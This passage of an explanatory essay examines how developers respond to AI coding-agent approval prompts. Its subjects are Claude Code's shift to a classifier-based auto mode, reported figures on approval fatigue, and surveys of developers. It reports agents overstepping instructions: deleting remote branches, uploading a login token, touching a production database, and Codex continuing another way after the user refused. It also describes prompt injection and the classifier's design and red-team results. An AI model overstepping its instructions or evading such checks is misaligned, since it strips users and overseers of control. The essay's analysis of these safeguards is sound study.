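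The wider 2023 mandate addressed that objection by covering every maintainer, regardless of downloads. It affected far more people than the first rule, but the earlier atomicwrites protest remains the best known. Easier compliance and seven months' notice probably also helped limit protest. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard sells support for a tool that verifies the origin of software, declined to take a side on mandates when TechTarget asked him in 2022. He said his group was trying to make protection easy enough "that people choose to do it".

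## Claude Code's approval prompts and what users did with them

Programmers who work with an AI coding agent may face a security decision dozens of times a day, whereas PyPI's maintainers had to set up two-factor authentication only once. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one of these agents. A user describes a task, and Anthropic's language model, Claude, carries it out by reading and editing files and running shell commands. These typed instructions can do almost anything on a computer, from running a test to wiping a database.

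Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user for permission before nearly every such step. These approval prompts were more fully a protective default than the Dutch donor law or PyPI's rule, because they mainly protected the person who could turn them off. Anthropic then changed the default and published figures on how users had responded to the prompts.

### The original default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls the original permissions "purposefully conservative". Every file write and shell command needed approval, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

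*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, describes some of the dangers recorded in an internal incident log. An agent deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote server after misreading an instruction, one uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and one tried to alter a database that live services depended on. In each case the model went further than the user intended. Another danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them.

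Claude Code now has six permission modes, which Anthropic's documentation describes. The original default survives as Manual mode.

| Mode | What happens to the agent's actions |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user approves most file edits, shell commands and network access |
| Accept edits | File edits inside the project go ahead, but most shell commands still need approval |
| Plan | The agent investigates and proposes a plan, and edits nothing until the user approves it |
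| Auto | A second model, the classifier, checks actions in place of the user |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything goes ahead without a prompt or a check |

Users in Manual mode can also give standing approval to particular commands. A user who found the prompts tiresome could therefore remove some and keep the rest, which the seat-belt interlock and Vista's on-off switch did not allow.

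### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview for its Team plan and made it generally available on 10 July. In this mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It then lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project. Most other actions go to the classifier, which blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for.

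According to the engineering post, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might mislead it. It doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages either, so text an attacker plants there can't reach it directly. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return.

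On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The change took effect that day, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. People who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the classifier's extra computation.

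On 22 October the company added that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to e-mail Enterprise administrators before making the same change for their organisations.

Claude Code at first kept Manual mode as the starting mode for enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through a cloud provider, so that administrators could review the switch to auto mode. That exception has ended, and Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan and provider for people using a recent version in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Administrators can turn auto mode off. Sessions still start in Manual mode in organisations that use the configuration for American health-privacy law, unless somebody has chosen another mode.

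Auto mode also suspends some of the users' own overrides. It ignores standing approvals broad enough to let the agent run any code until the user leaves the mode. Someone who had given such an approval could face more checking under the new default than before.

### What users did with the prompts

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to the August announcement. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people were clicking by reflex, a problem it calls approval fatigue. The company had reported 93% in March, and the rise could mean that users had become less attentive or that newer models proposed fewer objectionable commands.

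As with Vista's prompts, the approval rate alone can't show whether users were careless, since a careful reader would also approve most requests.

Anthropic contrasts this figure with how users respond to Claude's proposed plans, which they reject 39% of the time. The comparison is indirect because a plan involves design choices, and a user can dislike a plan that would do no damage. Rejecting a plan usually means asking for changes, which the screen offers as an option. Many of the people who see plans have also deliberately turned on Plan mode, so they want something to review. The contrast shows that users will consider and push back on some requests, but it doesn't show how many bad commands they approve.

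Other figures concern people who reduced the number of prompts:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that gave shell commands standing approval. About 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent.
- 62% had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

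The 62% figure is the easiest of these to misread. It includes both people who once told Claude Code to stop asking about a single command, such as the one that runs their tests, and people who never wanted to see a prompt again. Giving standing approval to a test command seems a reasonable use of a setting Anthropic provided. The figure also counts anything a user has ever done, so it can only rise as a given group of users gains experience.

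The 49.5% is more worrying because of the kind of rules involved. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allowed almost anything. Some may not have realised this. Someone who approves every use of the programming language Python may be thinking of their own scripts, but a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

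The 25% of sessions in which users bypassed the prompts is the clearest sign of people rejecting the default altogether. That is about twice the share of sessions in which Vista's prompts were off, though Vista's prompts appeared far less often. Both figures are shares of sessions, not of people. Some of the bypassed sessions presumably ran on isolated machines, where Anthropic had considered skipping the prompts acceptable. Its figures don't separate these from sessions on computers that held passwords.

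### The experiment with paid testers

To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that the tester should have refused. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

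Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company's head-to-head figures yield the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. A person reviewing the commands the classifier allowed would have caught 6 more out of 116.

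Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline. But Anthropic does not say how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous prompt. The people who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case the decline partly reflects differences between the testers.

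Even early in a session, five testers in six approved the dangerous command. If they had all stayed that alert, the share of dangerous commands they stopped would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%, still 72 points below the classifier's. Fatigue that built up during the session therefore explains little of the gap. Some testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts from other software. Others may not have understood what they were reading, since a shell command can be several lines of symbols. In Microsoft's laboratory tests, clearer wording greatly improved people's understanding of the Vista prompt. Anthropic tested only one kind of prompt, so its result does not show that people would do as badly with a better one.

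### How far to trust the comparison

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than a programmer whose own database is in danger. They might also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in an experiment could do real harm. But people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated, so the artificial setting could have raised or lowered the refusal rate. The testers missed so many dangerous commands that it is hard to believe real users catch most of them, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share they do catch.

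It isn't clear how much the testers resembled Claude Code's users. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. The announcement also doesn't give the classifier's rate of false alarms on the harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

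The March post partly fills this gap. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from Anthropic's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of these cases were collected because an employee had refused them, so the sample was partly selected for actions that a person had noticed. The post concludes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

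Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged Manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

These were real projects, which makes up for the main weakness of the experiment, but users chose their own mode. Those who had chosen auto mode by then may have been more experienced or may have used it for safer work. The selection of flagged sessions could also distort the result. If the safety systems flag attempts that auto mode then blocks, the auto mode group contains more sessions in which nothing bad happened, which lowers its percentage.

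Two outside organisations also tested the classifier, in tests that didn't involve people answering prompts. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with invented dangerous actions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Such attacks had succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the newest models without auto mode, so the classifier had few left to stop.

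Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and users who don't have to approve each step can leave it working for longer. The company says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. It also says that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but this figure compares people who chose the mode with people who didn't. Anthropic disclosed the classifier's failures and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But it designed the main experiment, chose the dangerous commands and published the results to justify a change it wanted to make.

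### Reactance, habit or effort

Anthropic counted clicks, rules and sessions. It published nothing on whether the prompts angered users or seemed to them to threaten their freedom, so the figures can't show how many people resisted because they disliked being controlled.

The testers had no reason to rebel by approving a dangerous command, since the prompt made approving easy. Someone defying the prompt would more likely have refused to engage with it. Inattention and incomprehension better explain why testers missed a command, and the decline over long sessions adds some support for habituation.

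The standing approvals and bypassed sessions are harder to interpret. Users may have wanted to save effort, since one rule saves hundreds of clicks. The prompts may also have been a poor fit for people working where a mistake would do no damage. Reactance is another possible explanation, because a programmer who has just told an agent to do something may resent being asked whether they meant it, as some of Vista's users did. But users who resented the prompts would have written the same rules as users who only wanted to finish sooner.

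Auto mode provides a rough test of why people bypassed the prompts. A prompt leaves the decision with the user, while auto mode's classifier can block an action without asking. Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside, so a user who wants one of those has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier ought to bother people more than the prompts did if they bypassed the prompts mainly to keep control, and it should suit them if they mainly wanted fewer interruptions. The second outcome looks likelier from the early reactions, but a better measure would be how many people who had been bypassing all checks accepted auto mode when Claude Code offered it. The August announcement came before the change, so it could not include that figure.

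The default alone also could not move all of those people, because anyone who had set bypass mode as their starting mode kept it unless they agreed to switch. The people it moved automatically were mostly those who still saw prompts, including the few who read them.

Whether the original prompts backfired overall depends on the alternative. Without any checks, every dangerous command would have run unless the model held back. If dangerous commands were equally common in every session, a quarter of sessions bypassed the prompts, and users in the rest were as watchful as the testers, users would have stopped about one dangerous command in ten (0.75 × 13.6%), or fewer once standing approvals are taken into account. That is very weak protection, but still better than none. The prompts would have backfired only if they had made people less careful in other ways, for example by leading them to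 give the agent access to things they would otherwise have kept from it. Anthropic's figures don't show whether this happened.

### How users received the new default

There is little sign that users protested publicly at losing the prompts. Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, wrote the day after the announcement that he "absolutely" accepted auto mode as better than constantly asking people for approval, but he questioned whether it was safe enough. He noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He thought a malicious package that looked like an ordinary step in running a project's tests might get past any version of auto mode. He preferred to run agents where they had no access to anything they could damage.

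Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, comes closer to an objection. By June he had moved all his own work into auto mode, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. He considers a default different because it also applies to people who never thought about it. He likes the option itself, and his complaint is about consent. Arad and Rubinstein's students similarly wanted the savings plan but disliked having the government set it up. Vonk, however, was worried about other users and showed no wish to give up auto mode in protest.

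In a newsletter for developers, Hightower (2026) also welcomed the change and compared human approval of long, unreadable commands to roulette. But he objected that responsibility for safety had moved to the classifier while most teams had not adapted the other safeguards around their agents.

Anthropic chose the customers interviewed in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. But the article also describes users turning checks back on. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and verifies each command himself when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to approving actions by hand before his reviews of colleagues' work go out. At Garner Health, the manager responsible for the software platform configured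 auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

These engineers disliked being asked about everything but wanted to be asked about some things, which is hard to reconcile with a general resistance to prompts. Three satisfied companies are too few to show how common this is. Users who preferred the old default could also restore it with a keystroke, so they had much less reason to complain publicly than drivers whose cars would not start.

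## Why developers loosen agent approvals

Anthropic's figures show that many Claude Code users removed approval prompts or clicked through them, but not why. In the summer of 2026, two groups of researchers asked developers for their reasons, and an experiment tested what people outside the software industry do when they can set an agent's rules themselves. The results make it possible to compare three explanations: reactance, fatigue, and a judgment about whether the harm a check might prevent justifies the time it takes.

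### What each explanation predicts

A developer may let an agent run any command without asking because they are angry, because they are tired, or because they have weighed the costs and benefits. The setting looks the same in each case, but the three explanations lead to different predictions about what else we would observe.

| | Reactance | Fatigue | Cost and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical complaint | Being controlled or patronised | Exhaustion, too many requests | Lost time |
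| When people loosen checks | Early, since even the first prompt threatens a freedom | Late, after many requests | When the agent works where it can do little harm |
| Which checks they loosen | All of them | All of them, because they no longer read which is which | Those on low-risk actions |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. If repeated threats to their freedom make people more sensitive, as Siegel and Rosenberg proposed, a developer could put up with approval prompts for a month and then opt out in anger. A developer weighing the benefits and drawbacks of prompts would also count tiredness as a drawback.

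The most useful evidence of why developers loosen approvals is how they treat dangerous requests. Tired developers approve these along with the rest, while those who weigh the risk still stop to read them. Developers who resent being controlled should dislike being asked even about dangerous requests.

### What developers complain about

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who build software with AI agents, then surveyed 115 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' experiences were. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and the other 8 had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

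The interviewees complained about effort and speed. One who reads and decides on every request said that this "really is exhausting". Another said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". A third saw no way to go through all the requests.

Salerno and colleagues report no complaints about being patronised. Such a complaint could have surfaced, because they drew their themes from what interviewees said rather than from a fixed list. But they asked how people responded to requests, not how the requests made them feel. Anyone who turned off every check at the outset, as reactance predicts, might also be among the 8 who skipped the permission questions.

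Some interviewees did feel that the agent had overridden their decisions. One refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. In the survey, 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents may do. People who feel this way have a reason to keep approvals, since removing them would give the agent even more freedom.

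The survey also found that 22.4% of developers refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time, while 20.6% approve requests by default. The first figure suggests that resentment of prompts is not widespread.

### Whether care declines as requests mount

A third of the survey respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher, because people may not notice or admit the change. Respondents also had trouble judging their own attention, since 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

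One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first, but the requests were all so similar that they stopped paying attention: "after that, I stopped caring". This could be fatigue, but it could also be learning, because someone who has approved the same harmless request fifty times knows more about it than they did at first. In the survey, 31.8% said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

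A developer who has learned that some requests are harmless, rather than grown tired of requests in general, should still read unfamiliar ones, and most respondents said they do. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. But the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so how careful respondents say they are may not reliably predict what they would catch.

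Deadlines also make developers less careful, however many requests they get. One interviewee with three hours to deliver work said he would read nothing, test the result, and ship it if it worked. This is closer to judging whether reading is worth the time than to fatigue, since he would presumably read more on a quieter day.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The survey did not ask how many approval requests developers saw, so the paper leaves others to test the hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. The nearest evidence is that developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand. The correlation is weak (about 0.22, where 1 is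 a perfect correlation), and the causation could run the other way if people who understand less find interruptions harder to cope with.

There is better evidence on when people loosen approvals. Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions, which Wu and colleagues cite, show that experienced users allow automatic approval more often than new ones. This counts against reactance, which predicts early opt-outs, but it could reflect either fatigue or growing trust. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving each step to watching the work.

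### Looser settings where harm is contained

Developers' answers about risk closely fit the explanation that they weigh possible harm against benefit. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, such as a sandbox that keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer. Clear limits on access made 81.3% more willing, and 98.1% were more willing when the agent would only read. However, 69.2% were less likely to let it delete files, 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights.

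Respondents chose these answers from a list, and it is easy to agree that one is more careful with dangerous things. The habits that Wu and colleagues asked about match this principle less well. Their respondents rated how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% (130 of 203) did so often for at least one type. That figure overstates the problem, because it includes developers who closely review everything except web searches. Developers did distinguish between actions by risk, but 21% still often let an agent read passwords and other sensitive files without close review. This was the lowest share for any type, and the highest was 36%, for using the internet and outside tools.

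A developer who weighs the pros and cons should also put other protections in place before relaxing approvals. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard, and in none did developers who gave agents more autonomy use the safeguard significantly more often. Greater autonomy was associated with less careful approval in 48 of 77 pairings of an activity with a type of action.

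Two other results are even harder to explain if developers are weighing risk. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also less careful than the others with six of the seven types of action.

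The difference between informed and uninformed developers remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more requests. The results could partly reflect some respondents' tendency to tick many boxes and choose high ratings. Developers in high-stakes work may also rely on tests, colleagues or restricted accounts that the questions about safeguards did not fully capture. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers watch the agent as it works instead of studying each request, and 57% of the sample said they watched and intervened when needed.

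Careful code review didn't carry over to approving agents' actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap small enough to be chance. Wu and colleagues point out that code reviewers can check a finished text at their own pace, whereas developers facing an approval prompt have to predict, mid-task, what a command will do. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were more careful with four of the riskier types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

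Developers may often approve requests hastily because the requests are hard to judge. If a prompt doesn't show what a command will change, studying it takes time and reveals little, so even a cautious person can reasonably skip that step. Some of the developers' wishes fit this explanation. Asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 66% of those who answered wanted more reliable work, 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted limits on it, and 19% wanted to be able to undo mistakes. One wanted to set the limits "without having to supervise every action".

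Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They rejected 251 because people finished the online questionnaire in under 13 minutes, which probably removed many fake answers but perhaps also some fast, impatient developers. Impatient people are the most likely to skip prompts, so the true rates could be higher than the survey found.

### Differences between developers

Wu and colleagues also asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, meaning that some people gave generally high ratings and others generally low ones. Differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%, even though 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy in testing, compared with 34% in planning. The remaining 70.3% includes chance and each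 developer's own reasons for treating activities differently.

This is weaker evidence against a cost-benefit explanation than it first appears. Some activities are surely riskier than others, but an activity's name is a poor guide to its risk. Running tests against a live database, for example, is more dangerous than planning changes to a private experiment. A developer who always works in a sandbox would also rate every activity differently from one who always works on live systems, and the calculation would count this as a difference between developers.

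Trait reactance could be another such difference, but nobody measured it. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) measured some other personal traits in *You Shall Not Pass!*. They asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers by the most autonomy each developer would accept. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and their results closely matched the models'.

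In 74% of the answers, developers would at most let AI do the work and wait for approval. In another 10%, AI could go ahead unless the developer vetoed it, and in 16% it could act with hardly any human involvement. Developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, as did those who were more comfortable with risk. Choudhuri and colleagues also asked developers how they saw each task. The odds of letting AI decide without approval were about a fifth lower for each standard deviation increase in how strongly developers identified with the task, and higher by a similar amount for each standard deviation increase in how demanding they rated it.

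A cost-benefit account predicts the effect of demand, and fatigue would also produce it. One developer who loved coding said there was "simply too much work to do" to keep doing it personally. The effect of identity comes closest to a threat to the self, because these developers were protecting work they saw as part of who they are. But it made them want more say over the agent and therefore more approvals. Such a developer might well resent an agent that takes over the interesting work, and would have no reason to switch off the prompt that keeps it in check.

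These effects are small. The factors Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the type of task, together explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding each person's general leaning raised this to 49%, consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that much depends on the individual. The type of task mattered more in this study than in Wu and colleagues', probably because the tasks included mentoring and talking to clients, which few people want to hand over.

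The answers are also older than the article. Choudhuri and colleagues describe the same mailing to 8,000 developers, with the same 1,193 replies, as *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), whose survey went out in July 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and developers may now accept more autonomy. Respondents were also describing the role they wanted AI to have over the next one to three years, not what they do when an approval prompt appears.

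Personal preferences affect smaller decisions too. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a 2025 study, asked 205 online participants which of their data an agent could use in different scenarios. A program that predicted their decisions was right 66.9% of the time without knowing their earlier answers, and its accuracy improved by 10.8% when it knew one to four of them. An agent could use such predictions to ask less often. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a deadline, so a program that learned from a tired developer's approvals would keep approving the kinds of requests the developer had stopped reading.

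### When people could write their own rules

If people dislike being asked for approval, they should welcome a way to decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave some participants this option. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering e-mail and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the user's request, and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

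One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. A third group set four standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of them chose it for all four categories. Even people with definite views often chose it. Before the task, everyone had judged two examples from each category. In 22 cases, a rule writer had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but only half of those cases led to the matching rule.

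This is poor support for reactance. The participants could have got rid of most prompts in under a minute but instead asked for them. They also reported feeling in control under all three systems, though Yan did not ask whether anything had made them angry or seemed to threaten their freedom.

However, keeping the decision did not mean using it well. The table gives the share of prompts about each unrequested action that participants approved.

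| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | Model chose when to ask | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
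| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Part of the difference arises because the strictest rule-writers had answered "never", so they saw no prompts in that category and don't appear in its figures. But even counting the actions that their rules blocked automatically, the rule-writers stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that was asked about everything. Yan added more people to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

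The number of prompts can't explain this either, since the rule-writers saw about 11 on average and the group asked about every action saw 18. Fatigue from more prompts would have produced the opposite result. Perhaps people who have just chosen to be asked feel that they have already been careful. They may also see a prompt they asked for as a courtesy rather than a warning. Yan's data can't show whether either explanation is right, and a session of 18 actions is too short to tell us how people behave after hundreds.

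Participants may have chosen "ask" partly because of the options they had. Each rule covered a whole category, so "allow" would have let through unwanted purchases and "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport. But this doesn't explain their choices about private information, where every action went too far and "never" would have had no downside. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never" there, though they didn't know in advance which requests would come.

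Yan's participants also had nothing at stake and little experience of prompts. Developers with something at stake and more experience are less keen on being asked. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 22.4% insisted on it, and nearly half of Claude Code's terminal users had written a standing approval for shell commands. The studies asked different questions of different people, but a likely reason for the difference is that prompts seem like little trouble to people who haven't answered many.

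### Where researchers have measured reactance towards AI

Researchers have found reactance towards AI systems in other settings. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 participants imagined they were about to do something unwise, such as ordering a burger and fries, or wasteful, such as watering the garden with a hose, and told a chatbot. The chatbot gave an order ("You should not use a hosepipe"), made a polite suggestion, or pretended to blurt out its disapproval and then correct itself.

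The order aroused more reactance than the polite suggestion and made people less willing to follow the advice, but participants found the polite chatbot dull. The pretended slip also aroused reactance, but it was funnier and more engaging than the polite suggestion and more persuasive than the order. These results agree with the older research on forceful language. Like much of that research, the experiment had no group that received no advice, so it can't show how much reactance the chatbot caused simply by commenting.

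Cox's chatbot judged a decision the user had made, whereas with an approval prompt the user judges the agent's proposal. The prompt doesn't include the word "should", and approving takes one keystroke. A coding agent that refused a developer's own instruction would be a closer parallel to Cox's chatbot, and Claude Code's auto mode can do something similar when its classifier blocks a command the developer wanted.

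Unsolicited help is more like an approval prompt, because both interrupt people who are busy with something else. Cox and colleagues describe research by Meinhardt and others on software meant to help people spend less time on social media. The software triggered reactance when people felt it did not suit their situation. A developer may find a prompt about a routine test just as badly timed. But the software gets in the way of something people want to do for its own sake, whereas the developer has delegated the work and mostly wants the agent to get on with it. A prompt delays that work, so the developer has more reason to feel held up than opposed.

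Reactance may also depend on how human a system seems, but the findings conflict. Cox and colleagues cite a study of dietary advice in which text commands aroused more reactance than commands from a robot that used gestures and other non-verbal cues. In a study of advice on saving energy and resources, reactance rose when the adviser seemed more like a social being, especially if its language was controlling. Neither study shows how people would react to an approval prompt in a terminal, which is plain text with little personality.

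When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o to get it back. In Brehm's terms, the company had eliminated a freedom that people valued and had been using, which is when reactance should be strongest. But the title of a 2026 study of the backlash, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, sounds more like grief than defiance. People who miss a companion and people who resent losing a choice will both demand the model's return, so the campaign alone doesn't show how much of the anger was reactance.

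An approval prompt takes nothing away from the user. Even the change to auto mode, which removed prompts by default, met little public protest. The GPT-4o case suggests that AI users can object loudly when a company removes something they care about, but not that they will object to an approval prompt.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have given a reactance scale to people who approve an AI agent's actions. In the most relevant studies, Salerno and colleagues did not ask about anger or threatened freedom, Yan asked about effort, uncertainty, control, understanding and willingness to use the system, and Wu and colleagues say they wrote their questions for the survey and did not use validated psychological scales. Research on approval prompts is only about a year old, so a study could easily have gone unnoticed.

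The evidence against reactance is indirect. Developers' complaints, their delay in loosening checks, and some people's insistence on being asked all fit the other explanations better, but they don't rule out a minority who switch off every check on the first day because they object to a program questioning them. Surveys would group them with developers who give agents a lot of autonomy because they trust the agent or work in a sandbox.

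Developers probably loosen approvals both because they judge some checks not worth the interruption and because they tire of prompts. The first reason explains their choice of settings, such as why they give standing approval to file reading but withhold administrator rights. Fatigue better explains how they handle the remaining prompts, since a developer can sensibly decide to keep a check on deletions and then approve one unread at the end of a long day. That would explain the gap between the careful principles in Salerno and colleagues' survey and the looser habits in Wu and colleagues'. But the evidence for fatigue among developers is still mostly self-reports and the decline that Anthropic saw in its testers. Nobody has yet randomly assigned developers to see few or many prompts.

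An experiment could test all three explanations at once. Researchers would randomly vary how many prompts developers see and whether the agent works on a disposable copy or on something valuable. They would ask about anger and felt threat early in the session and again later, include a few requests that should be refused, and let developers turn the prompts off at any time. If fatigue matters, developers who see more prompts should miss more of the bad requests. If costs and benefits matter, more developers should turn prompts off when the agent works on the disposable copy. If reactance matters, those who report anger after the first few prompts should turn them off soonest, even when prompts are rare. Detecting a half-point difference on a nine-point threat scale would take about 250 developers per group if answers varied as much as in the Swedish experiments.

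The questions would need some rewriting. On the usual scale, participants report whether somebody tried to make decisions for them, but an approval prompt leaves the decision with the user. A developer who resents prompts is more likely to feel second-guessed about whether they meant their instructions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) provides a model for the rewriting. It adapted a three-question reactance scale, originally written for health warnings, to advice from people and AI systems. An approval prompt is a kind of warning, so the original scale might need less adjustment here.
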